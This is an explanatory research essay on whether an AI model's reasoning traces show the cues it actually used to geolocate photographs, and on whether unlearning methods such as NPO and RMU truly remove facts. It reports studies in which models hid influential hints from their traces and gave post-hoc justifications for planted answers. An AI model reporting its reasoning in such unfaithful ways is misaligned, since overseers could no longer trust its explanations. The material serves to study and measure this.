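| Photograph | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, grassy plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but about 110 miles off when asked for a point |
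| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | Ganges River, India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

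Alexander concludes that o3 is very good at the task and seems to use cues that people can understand, such as plants, rock types and the colour of the sky. But o3's explanation of how it located the plain did not satisfy him, because it settled on the region too quickly for the evidence it gave.

The river photograph comes closest to testing whether a stated reason affected o3's answer. o3 had ranked the Mekong fourth, and its stated reason was that upstream dams now trap silt and have turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. When Alexander reran the prompt and added that the picture was from 2008, the Mekong moved to first place, as expected if the dams had counted against it. But this was one repeat with one photograph, and the new guess was still more than a thousand miles from the right stretch of river.

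When Alexander told o3 the correct location of the house, however, it replied that in hindsight it should have known. It could explain the right answer as readily as the wrong one, so its ability to give reasons for a location is poor evidence that it used those reasons to choose it.

o3's success may depend partly on how much it learned about a place in training, though it mentions only sand and sky in its explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes one reader's test with ten photographs. o3 named the exact resort in Costa Rica and came within a kilometre in Jerusalem, but it placed central Illinois in Japan and Buffalo, New York, in Wales. The reader concluded that it did best at tourist destinations, where people take many pictures. Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb, since Piper's beach and his Nepalese trail attract tourists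 and his old house does not.

Another reader suggested that o3 had guessed Nepal because the kind of person who plants a fantasy flag on a mountain tends to go to Everest. Alexander replied that the trace was clearly about the trail to the base camp, not the camp itself. That reply answers the objection only if the trace accurately reflects how o3 reached its guess. He gave a better answer by testing o3 on other vague mountain pictures. It recognized Mount Fuji immediately, but Mount Olympus only on its third guess.

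### Hints that the trace leaves out

To measure how often traces omit a cue, researchers need a cue they know the model used. They can create one by asking a question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Suppose a hint changes 50 of 200 answers to the hinted one, and the traces for 10 of those 50 mention the hint. The admission rate is 10/50, or 20%. The other 150 traces don't count, because nothing suggests the hint affected them. Some of the 50 changes may be due to chance, so the researchers should also repeat the questions without the hint and count how many answers change anyway.

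Turpin and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic applied the approach to reasoning models in 2025. One way to plant a hint is to arrange the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer is always "A". *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports in its summary of this work that such hints can strongly influence the answers without being mentioned in the traces. A researcher who used those traces to list what the model relied on would miss the hint, which is the only influence the experiment had established.

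*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave models true hints about where photographs were taken. It added "I took this photo near X" to street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities, where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km away. Across five models, 24.6% of the answers named X. The hint mattered most at sites that the models usually failed to place within a kilometre without it. At those sites, when X was up to 3 km away, the median answer was exactly as far from the true location as X was.

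Zhang and Wang then tested whether listing visual evidence would make the models rely on the picture rather than the hint. Before answering, three of the models had to fill in a checklist covering infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain, and write "not visible" where they saw nothing relevant. The researchers compared 2,538 pairs of answers with and without the checklist. At the difficult sites, accuracy did not change, and the models named the hinted place in 22.1% of answers either way. At the easier sites, accuracy rose by 1.04 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

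The models completed the checklist, marking vegetation "not visible" in 21 to 30% of responses, depending on the model, but always writing something about architecture. A program that tags traces by category would therefore have found architecture in every response, including those in which the model repeated the user's hint. None of the five categories covered the hint, so the experiment does not measure whether the models would have reported using it. It does show that a detailed list of visual clues can accompany an answer that came from another source.

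This result seems to conflict with the gain from clue analysis in *Doxing via the Lens*, but the two experiments differ. Zhang and Wang gave the models a hint in both conditions and required a fixed set of categories, while *Doxing via the Lens* gave no hint and let the models choose their clues. Zhang and Wang suggest that a checklist can only reorganize evidence a model has already extracted, which would explain why it didn't help with photographs that had little to extract.

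### Masking the cue that the trace names

Cue masking can test a trace directly. If the model really used the cue it named, hiding that cue should affect the answer more than hiding something else of the same size. For the Dutch street, the check would go as follows:

1. Give the model the original photograph several times. Record its usual answer, how often the answer varies, and which cues the traces name.
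2. Choose one named cue, such as the yellow plates, and an informative cue of equal area that the traces don't name, such as part of the row of roadside posts.
3. Make two copies of the photograph. Mask the plates in one and the posts in the other, filling both gaps in the same way.
4. Give each copy to the model as many times as the original, without mentioning the mask.
5. Compare the answers, then read the new traces.

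The repeats in step 1 are necessary because a model may change its answer even when the picture stays the same. If it does so in 10% of runs, a mask that changes 12% of answers has had almost no effect. The comparison also needs many photographs, since the effects of one pair of masks can differ for reasons unrelated to the trace.

| Plates masked (named) | Posts masked (not named) | Most likely reading |
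|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer stays | The answer depended on the plates, as the trace claimed |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needed both cues and the trace omitted one, or any mask of this size disrupts the answer |
| Answer stays | Answer changes | The answer depended on the posts, and the trace named the wrong cue |
| Answer stays | Answer stays | Either cue was enough, or neither mattered |

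Researchers can separate the two readings in the second row by masking an uninformative patch of the same size, such as bare wall. If the model's answer doesn't change under that mask, disruption is an unlikely explanation.

The last row is the hardest to interpret, especially when the answer stays the same but the explanation changes. With the plates hidden, the model may still answer "the Netherlands" but now cite the brick paving. It may really be relying on the paving, as with the redundant cues discussed earlier. Or it may have recognized the street and would have given some reason for its answer whatever the picture contained. Masking each newly cited cue in turn, as in the earlier tests on text, would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the model gives the same answer even when no informative cues are left, it probably wrote its explanations to fit the answer.

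*Doxing via the Lens* includes informal versions of the first half of this check. o3 identified the Dushu Lake Christian Church in Suzhou, China, from a photograph that showed its stainless-steel cross. When the cross was covered, o3 could name only the city, citing the broad water and the skyline. In other photographs, including one from Cleveland, o3 still found the location after the researchers covered a single clue. Without a control mask, the church example can't show how much of the effect came from losing the cross in particular.

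The researchers also blurred location-relevant clues by hand in a small set of photographs. The share that o3 placed within 564 metres fell from 47.4% to 6.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 50% to 25%. They did not blur other areas of the same size for comparison.

A mask must hide the cue completely, because a damaged cue can mislead the model. In one photograph, moderate noise made o3 misread signs for "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood", which made its answer less accurate. With more noise, it stopped using the text, relied on other clues and partly recovered. A test with only moderate noise would have made the signs look indispensable.

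### Unlearning one step of a trace

Masking a named cue, such as the plates, hides it but leaves the fact about it in the model. Tutek and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that targets the stored content instead. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with added controls in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. A step in a trace has *parametric faithfulness* if it matches something in the model's weights that helps to produce the answer.

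The test uses questions to which the model gives the same answer with and without a written trace. Researchers train the model to give a lower probability to the content words in one step of the trace, while other training limits the change to the rest of its output. They then ask the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step's content contributed to the original answer. They repeat this for every step, with five rounds of unlearning each, and count the question as a success if any of the altered models gives a different answer.

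Unlearning can disturb a model in other ways, so Mitsuhashi and colleagues added two controls. They unlearned an unrelated step from another question and, separately, the original step with its words shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the meaning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama 3 8B, a small open model, changed its answer.

| Question set | Real step | Unrelated step | Shuffled step |
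|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

Unlearning an unrelated sentence had 61% as much effect as unlearning a step from the trace. Without the controls, the traces would appear to reflect the model's stored reasoning on 36.3% of questions. In one example, the model correctly chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Unlearning the step about eyeglasses changed its answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about things taking decades to decompose.

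The scoring rule contributes to this, because a longer trace has more steps that could change the answer by accident. If unlearning any one step has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one accidental change is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, for three steps and 40% for ten. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of steps for both the controls and the real steps.

The average difference of 14.2 percentage points between real and unrelated steps is still evidence that some stored content mattered. Unlearning an unrelated step had only 11% as much effect on the probability of the original step, so this control mostly left the original step intact. The shuffled control is harder to interpret because a model may be able to work out the statement from its scrambled words. Subtracting that score could therefore remove part of the real effect along with the accidental one.

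In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap between real steps and controls was much smaller. The researchers suggest that larger models may have more ways to reach an answer, but they did not test this. If they are right, a model could use a fact and still give the same answer after losing it, just as it can use the posts when someone hides the plates, so an unchanged answer would not prove that the trace was unfaithful.

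### Explanations for a planted memory

Wang, Li and colleagues planted false memories in a reasoning model, rather than removing something from it, and looked at how the model explained them. They took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and fine-tuned it to associate each one with a particular wrong answer. The model then answered the questions again, writing a trace each time.

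The model sometimes gave the planted answer and wrote a trace that argued for it. The researchers call this *post-hoc explanation* because they had supplied the answer before the model wrote any reasons. It was more common in models trained to imitate a stronger model's output (distillation) than in models trained by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning), and less common in larger models.

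They also tracked how strongly the model favored each answer as it wrote the trace. When the model ended on the planted answer, it had preferred that answer throughout. In other examples, it preferred the planted answer at first and gradually shifted to the correct one. A trace can therefore follow an answer that is already settled or change the answer, and the finished trace may look equally reasonable in both cases.

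In a further experiment, the researchers tested the planted memory against a misleading cue by adding a sentence to the trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert favored a third answer. R1-Llama-8B, a small distilled model, gave the answer in the cue 37.8% of the time and the planted answer 38.1%, so memory and the written text influenced its answers about equally.

To find which parts of the model resolve this conflict, the researchers selected the 5% of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) whose activity best predicted which answer the model gave. Copying these heads' activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. This is stronger evidence than the wording of a trace, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and the answer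 changed.

The planted memories are artificial, however. Eight passes of training on a wrong answer may create a stronger association than an ordinary mention of a place does, so the experiment does not show how common post-hoc explanation is in normal use. The training could also have changed a belief behind the answer. A model trained to answer "Belgium" for the Dutch street might also learn the false belief that Belgian plates are yellow and actually use it to reach the answer. The experiment would count its trace as a post-hoc explanation even though the trace included the belief that determined the answer.

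The researchers then tried to make models depend less on memorized answers with FARL, a method that alternates reinforcement learning with unlearning of the answers to the training questions. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics and logic rose from 72.5% to 86.9% with reinforcement learning alone and to 89.1% with FARL. In other subjects, it rose from 71.6% to 74.5% with reinforcement learning alone and to 75.7% with FARL. Unlearning memorized answers therefore did not damage reasoning here and may have helped it slightly. But a domain fact about plates or posts is much broader than the answer to one question, and the model may need it for many questions.

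### From a trace to a candidate fact

Suppose the model in the opening example still locates 50 of 100 photographs after the signs and plates are masked, and 30 of its new traces mention roadside posts. Unlike the accuracy figure alone, the traces suggest a fact to investigate. If they describe the posts correctly, they also show that the model has that knowledge. The next step is to mask the posts in those 30 photographs, with equal masks elsewhere as controls, and see whether the answers change.

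Researchers should run the same test on cues that the traces never mention. If hiding the paving changes many answers, facts about paving belong on the list too, even if the model rarely or never writes about them. The list still contains only candidates for deletion, because the model may not need the fact about posts once it can see the plates again. Only a test on the altered model can show whether it does. The altered model's traces may also help, since they sometimes contain a fact that the deletion was supposed to remove.

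## Deleting facts from the model as the direct test

Once researchers have a list of facts a model may be using, they can try to remove those facts from its weights and test it on the same photographs again. This tests step 5 of the argument directly, because it changes the model instead of the picture. The test is only as reliable as the removal method, and current methods often hide a fact without removing it, or damage the model in other ways.

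### Two methods of unlearning

Engineers usually start with a *forget set*, texts that state the unwanted facts, and a *retain set*, texts about other things. They then adjust the model's weights, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

ℓ_forget(θ) + γ · ℓ_retain(θ)

The number γ sets how much importance training gives to keeping other abilities. Methods differ mainly in how they define the two losses.

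The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, trains the model to make the forget texts less likely. Nothing limits how unlikely they can become, so training keeps pushing after the model has stopped producing them, and its output eventually breaks down in general. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name (NPO) to prevent this. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse ones. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives the loss as:

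ℓ_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log( P_θ(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ) ) ]

- x is a prompt from the forget set, such as a question about which countries use yellow plates, and y is the answer that the model should lose.
- P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and P_ref(y | x) is the probability from an unchanged copy of the original model.
- σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
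- β is a positive number that sets how quickly the pressure to forget eases off.
- E is the average over the forget set.

If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the loss for one example simplifies to (2/β) · log(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39, when r = 1, and drops to 0.19 when the answer has become a tenth as likely. It can't go below zero. The gradient is the one used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start and 0.18 when r = 0.1, so the updates weaken as the model forgets. If β is close to zero, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

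*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which tests models for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) write out its losses in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*:

ℓ_forget(θ) = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² ], averaged over the forget set

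ℓ_retain(θ) = E[ ‖M_θ(x) − M_θ₀(x)‖² ], averaged over the retain set

Here M_θ(x) denotes the activations at one chosen layer when the model processes text x, and θ₀ denotes the original weights. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets its length, and ‖·‖² is squared distance. The forget loss pulls the activations for every text on the target topic toward the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information. The retain loss keeps the activations for other texts where they were. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on the WMDP biology questions without greatly lowering MMLU scores.

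Neither NPO nor RMU checks whether a fact has been removed from the weights. NPO's loss falls as soon as the model becomes less likely to give the answer, whatever the reason. RMU acts on a whole topic, so unlearning the colours of number plates might also make the model worse at reading the plates.

### Mask, unlearn and resupply

Combining unlearning with masking can show what the residual accuracy depends on. Suppose again that a model places 80% of street photographs in the right country, and 50% after researchers mask the signs and plates. The floor is 10%. Its traces on the masked photographs often mention roadside posts. The researchers then proceed as follows:

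1. Unlearn the facts about plates and posts, and check with direct questions in several wordings that the model no longer gives them.
2. Test the altered model on the original and the masked photographs.
3. Repeat the masked test with the deleted facts written in the prompt.
4. Before and after unlearning, give the model an unrelated task that needs the same kind of elimination, such as finding a fault in an engine from a list of symptoms and rules.

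The table gives invented results for two possible outcomes.

| Test | Original model | Unlearned, residual depended on the facts | Unlearned, residual did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80% | 62% | 77% |
| Masked photographs | 50% | 14% | 46% |
| Masked, with the facts in the prompt | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Engine faults | 70% | 69% | 69% |

If masked accuracy falls to 14%, the model has lost 36 of the 40 points it had above the floor. The plates were already masked, so the loss must come mostly from deleting the facts about posts. The recovery to 48% then shows that the model can still see the posts and work out a country from a fact about them. Step 4 of the argument would then be right, because the model did reason its way to the country, but step 5 would be wrong, because deleting a few facts stopped it from doing so.

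The 62% on the original photographs is the figure that matters for privacy. The signs are visible again in those photographs, so the model can use them instead of the posts. To lower that figure, engineers would also have to delete the knowledge that makes signs informative, such as where people speak Dutch, and the model needs that knowledge for many harmless tasks.

Masked accuracy of 46% would not show that the model can do without domain facts, because it may have used a fact about brick paving that nobody deleted. Concluding that it can would repeat the error in step 3, with facts in place of cues. With only 100 photographs, a difference of four correct answers could also be due to chance.

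If accuracy recovers when researchers supply the facts in the prompt, the model may be using the prompt alone, or the prompt may be helping it retrieve facts that unlearning had only hidden. Researchers could tell these apart by supplying a false fact, such as that the posts stand in Denmark. A model that relies on the prompt will then answer Denmark, while one that still has the original fact may continue to answer the Netherlands.

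If the facts in the prompt don't help but the engine task is unaffected, the unlearning may have damaged the model's handling of posts as a topic, a particular risk with RMU. Researchers should also unlearn an equal number of unrelated facts as a control. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiment on the steps of a trace, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed many answers.

### Facts that return by derivation

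A model can lose a fact and still work it out from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If that fact is deleted but the model still has the facts that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, it can infer that Wyatt is her child. This kind of inference is wrong for stepchildren, but it is right often enough for the model to recover deleted facts.

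They call removal that blocks such inferences *deep unlearning*. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of rules, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K by applying the rules as often as possible. An unlearning method that removes the facts U has deeply unlearned the target fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

meaning that k does not follow from what is left. There is usually a choice of what to remove. In the example, deleting either the fact about the husband or the one about the father blocks the inference. A set of deletions is *minimal* if leaving out any one of them would let the target return.

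Wu and colleagues measure a method's recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest score. They also measure its accuracy, the share of all other facts that it left in place. Suppose a model knows 700 facts and a minimal set has 4. A method that removes 3 of the 4 and 70 of the other 696 has a recall of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.90. If recall is below 1, some route to the target remains, so a method with high recall can still fail.

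They taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to delete 55 relationships, one at a time, with four methods including gradient ascent and NPO. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, so deleting one fact also removed 23% of the unrelated ones. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss, but deep unlearning is harder because blocking every derivation of one fact can mean deleting more than ten others.

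Deletion did the most damage to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two larger models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. If geography behaves similarly, deleting a fact about Dutch posts would harm the model's knowledge of other roadside objects more than its knowledge of chemistry.

Most evidence about places doesn't follow strict rules of this kind. A model that has lost the fact about yellow plates may retain many descriptions of Amsterdam streets with yellow plates, each of which makes the Netherlands only somewhat more likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) allows for such uncertainty. It extracts related facts from the unlearned model and uses a stronger model to assess whether they are enough to infer the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) instead traces a target back to its supporting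 facts to decide which of them to remove as well.

Wu and colleagues ask what follows from the remaining facts, whether or not the model would draw the conclusion. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, test whether it does. Their benchmark turns pairs of facts into questions that need more than one step. From the facts that Louis Joseph was a French citizen and that France is in Europe, for example, it asks on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. There are six kinds of question, each based on a different form of logical inference. The score is

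forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

which is one minus retention, measured on a changed model instead of a changed input. The table gives some of the percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Ruling out alternatives | Arguing back from a false consequence | Combining conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 | 74.7 |
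| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 | 44.3 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 | 87.9 |

With NPO, the model lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that argue back from a false consequence. Someone who asked only direct questions would think the facts were mostly gone. NPO also did poorly on questions that require ruling out alternatives, the kind of reasoning a model would use to choose the Netherlands over Luxembourg.

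The results for RMU don't fit this account. The model still answered most direct questions, so it had kept most of the facts, but it failed most questions that required it to rule out alternatives or combine conditions. Unlearning most likely damaged its ability to answer those questions. Another method raised Llama's accuracy on one kind of question by 55% of its original value. Forget quality also isn't corrected for guessing. A model that no longer knows Louis Joseph's nationality could still guess Europe from his name. The score therefore reflects damage and luck as well as the loss of facts. Resupplying the facts and testing the model on an unrelated task would help to separate them.

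A model can even learn a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing any reasoning. Other models learned a coin's bias from individual tosses, or a function's definition from input-output pairs.

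This took a lot of evidence, with 5,045 training examples for each hidden city. The researchers call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns. Their experiment tested learning during training, so it doesn't show that a model can recover a deleted fact from its remaining knowledge. It is a warning to developers who filter a fact out of the training data or continue training a model after unlearning, since indirect evidence in the data they train on may restore what they removed. The model also relied on stored facts, because it needed the locations of other cities to identify Paris from its distances to them.

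### Hidden facts and derived facts

If a deleted fact reappears, the model may still have had it stored or may have inferred it from other facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish these two cases by using facts that can't be derived from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. A model can't infer the year a particular ship sank from the year a treaty was signed.

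They count a fact as removed if the weights would be the same had the fact been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had lost this fact should have the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, or how much you can learn about one from the other.

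Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger use an attack. They make the model unlearn a collection of facts, then retrain it on 628 of them and test it on the remaining 157. Retraining can't teach the model the test facts, because they don't follow from the others. If the model answers those correctly again, the facts were still in the weights and unlearning had only hidden them.

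For knowledge from the model's original training, this attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the information was still in the model. The result held for RMU, for a version of gradient ascent with a retain set, and for training on wrong answers, at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The 88% does not subtract the 25% that a model can get by guessing among four choices. If the original model scored 60%, recovering 88% of that would mean scoring 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original model's accuracy above what guessing gives.

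The results differed for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. They taught the model random birthdays for random names, made it unlearn them and ran the same attack. Recovery stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. They also ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it got at most 31.2% right, not far above guessing. Experiments on invented facts, such as the family relationships of Wu and colleagues, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for plate colours, which models learn in their original training.

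Hiding facts about posts from the model is enough to test whether its accuracy on masked photographs depended on them, because the model only has to be unable to use them during the test. But a developer who promises that the model can no longer locate people needs the facts to be gone, or at least very hard to recover. To check this, the developer could make the model unlearn the posts of 50 countries, retrain it on 40 of them, and see if it recognizes the other ten countries' posts. The test would be fair only if neighbouring countries didn't share designs.

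Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack can fail to find hidden facts, for example if each one is hidden in a different place. The attack also can't test whether a skill has been removed, since a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent parts. It can therefore show whether facts about posts remain in the weights, but not whether a general ability to reason about places remains.

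### Reasoning traces after unlearning

Unlearning becomes harder when a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to reasoning models and found that accuracy on hazardous questions fell as intended. But another model classified 19.7% of the traces as still adding relevant facts, ruling out wrong options or pointing to the right one. Forcing the model to start with an empty trace did not reliably prevent these leaks.

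Both methods also damaged reasoning. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark declined after RMU and fell to zero after NPO. A model with such damaged reasoning would score very low on masked photographs whatever facts it still had, so the design should include the unrelated task. The researchers propose R²MU, which extends RMU to the steps of the trace and adds training on worked reasoning to protect that ability. They report much less leakage and strong results on reasoning benchmarks.

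In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) later found a different problem with R²MU when they used it to make models forget invented authors. On at least 95% of the prompts about those authors, the trace collapsed, often into repeated symbols with no final answer. Such a trace leaks nothing, so the unlearning looks successful if only leakage is measured. The collapse may be limited to the forgotten topic, and reasoning benchmarks would then not detect it. A model whose trace collapsed whenever it saw a roadside post would fail on the masked photographs because of the collapse rather than a missing fact.

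*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how different methods of deleting facts fail. After gradient ascent, models tended to replace the forgotten fact with an invented one. Models trained to answer with a refusal could still reveal the fact in the trace. Invented facts would distort the photograph test, because a model that now identifies Dutch posts as Danish will be wrong more often than one that has no information about them. Masked accuracy would then overstate how much the original model depended on the fact.

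GUARD trains the model to write a coherent trace that ends in uncertainty, followed by a refusal. Another model creates the training data by rewriting the model's own disclosures. *REDaCT* doesn't change the weights. A detector checks the trace sentence by sentence, cuts it at the first one that reveals a forgotten fact, and inserts a learned signal that steers the model toward a refusal. Both methods avoid most of the collapse, but they specify what the model should say instead of the fact. Maccoby and Wang describe their method as mitigation rather than deletion, and the deletion test needs a model that can't use the fact at all.

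### Sixty invented authors

*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines whether a fact that disappears from a model's answers but remains in its reasoning traces is still stored in the weights. A *canary* is a distinctive phrase that researchers plant in training data so they can recognize it later.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on short biographies of 60 invented authors, each with its own canary phrase. In the training examples, the biography appeared first in the reasoning trace and then in the answer. They then used NPO to make the model unlearn the biographies, but applied the loss only to the answers. They tested the model by giving it the first six tokens of each canary phrase and checking whether the complete phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer.

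Before unlearning, all 60 answers contained the canary. Afterwards, 36 answers (0.60) and 50 traces (0.83) contained it, a difference of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.35). This difference is not necessarily the share of authors that the weights still encode but the answers omit.

In 12 of the 14 cases behind the difference, however, the answer repeated the opening words from the prompt and stopped. NPO had apparently trained the model to end its answers early, while the trace, which the unlearning loss never covered, continued as it had in training.

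The researchers also replaced the model's trace with a short fixed text that did not contain the canary, leaving the weights unchanged. They did this for two models trained and unlearned in the same way from different random starting points. The table shows the share of answers that contained the complete canary.

| Text before the answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 0.60 | 0.68 |
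| "Completing a fact I know about" the author | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| "Completing a fact about" the author | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| An empty trace | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The weights are the same within each column, so the differences come from the text before the answer. Removing the trace lowered the answer rate by 0.23 in the first model, as much as the original gap, and raised it to nearly 1.00 in the second. Since the answer rate can change this much while the weights stay the same, it can't be a direct measure of what they store. The swap also changed the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so the effect isn't specific to canaries, and the experiment doesn't show what causes it.

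The gap also depends on how a program splits the output into trace and answer. With a model based on Llama, unlearning had no effect on the answers, but the measured gap was −0.92. Most of the model's outputs lacked the marker that ends the trace, so the program counted the whole text as the answer. If it had counted the whole text as the trace, the gap would have been +0.92.

These results don't show that the facts were gone. Li and colleagues suggest that the canaries in the traces may echo the training format. But the canaries were invented, and the prompt contained only the opening of each, so a trace that completes one is strong evidence that the weights still encode it in some form. The evidence is clearer for the second model, which completed nearly every canary once its own trace no longer interfered. Its gap of 0.18 badly understated how much it had kept. The audit undermines the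 use of the gap to detect or measure hidden storage.

In another check, the researchers supplied the correct words of each canary up to some point and asked for the next token. After unlearning, the first model's top prediction was right 90 to 96% of the time. They don't treat this as proof of memory either, because they did not test how predictable the phrases were for a model that had never seen them.

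Unlearning also damaged the model's general abilities. It answered 28 of 60 everyday questions correctly, down from 43, and gave the name of an invented author when asked about the largest mammal. For the street photographs, researchers should run the unlearned model both with its own trace and with a fixed one. If masked accuracy is 14% in one case and 46% in the other, the result reflects the trace more than the missing facts.

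### Facts in an external database

Deletion is much easier to verify when facts are stored outside the weights. A *limited memory language model* learns in training to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. For example, one entry links Geri Halliwell to the Spice Girls through the relation "famous for". To delete a fact, an administrator removes its entry and any entries that state the same thing under other names.

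Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, asked the same questions under three conditions: with the database complete, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and all lookups switched off. If the model still answers correctly with lookups off, the answer must come from its weights or a guess. If it answers correctly after the deletion only when lookups are on, the answer must depend on something else in the database.

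Without lookups, the model gave the deleted answer in only about 13 of 12,228 tests (0.11%). With lookups on, the share of correct answers after deletion depended on what else the database contained. It was 0.7% with the model's original database and 3.7% with a simple one that the researchers built. It rose to 13.6% when they added entries that led to the same answer by another route. For example, after the researchers delete the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry for the seat of government might still give Washington, D.C.

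The researchers recorded every entry the model retrieved before giving each of these answers. None of the entries stated the deleted fact, and the researchers conclude that the model rebuilt the answer from similar ones. As they point out, complete deletion already guarantees that no entry states the fact. The better evidence for their explanation is that more answers stayed correct when the database contained more alternative routes to them.

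The 13.6% accuracy after deletion also understates how much survived, because the model often failed even with the complete database. In the version with alternative routes, it was right only about 33% of the time before deletion, so it retained about 41% of its accuracy. With the original database, it retained less than 2%. The near-zero score without lookups may be partly because the model has learned to depend on them and does badly at any factual question when they are off.

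Even after exact deletion, therefore, neighbouring facts can bring the answer back, as Wu and colleagues describe. But here researchers can see which neighbours the model used and delete those too. If a model of this kind could also read photographs, they could remove the entry for Dutch roadside posts, test the model on the masked streets, and then restore the entry, without retraining the model or changing the weights that do the reasoning.

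## Whether residual accuracy shows an ability that cannot be removed

Someone who calls an ability unremovable may be making any of three claims:

1. Deleting domain facts will not stop the inference.
2. Nothing will stop it without the loss of some useful ability.
3. Developers can silence the inference, but the model will still be able to make it.

If engineers deleted everything a model knows about Dutch streets, it could no longer place the photograph of the bakery, but it also couldn't help a Dutch driving instructor. This would show that the ability can be deleted, though perhaps not without losing useful abilities too. If they instead trained the model to decline all questions about locations, and a user got an answer by rewording the question, that training would have failed to suppress the ability. This wouldn't show whether the ability could be deleted, or whether deleting it would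 remove useful abilities.

The claim is that if altering a model lowers its accuracy at the unwanted inference on unaltered photographs to near the floor, its score on useful tasks will always fall well below the original model's. A single counterexample would refute this. A masking experiment doesn't alter the model, so residual accuracy can't support the claim without a further premise about how models store and use what they know.

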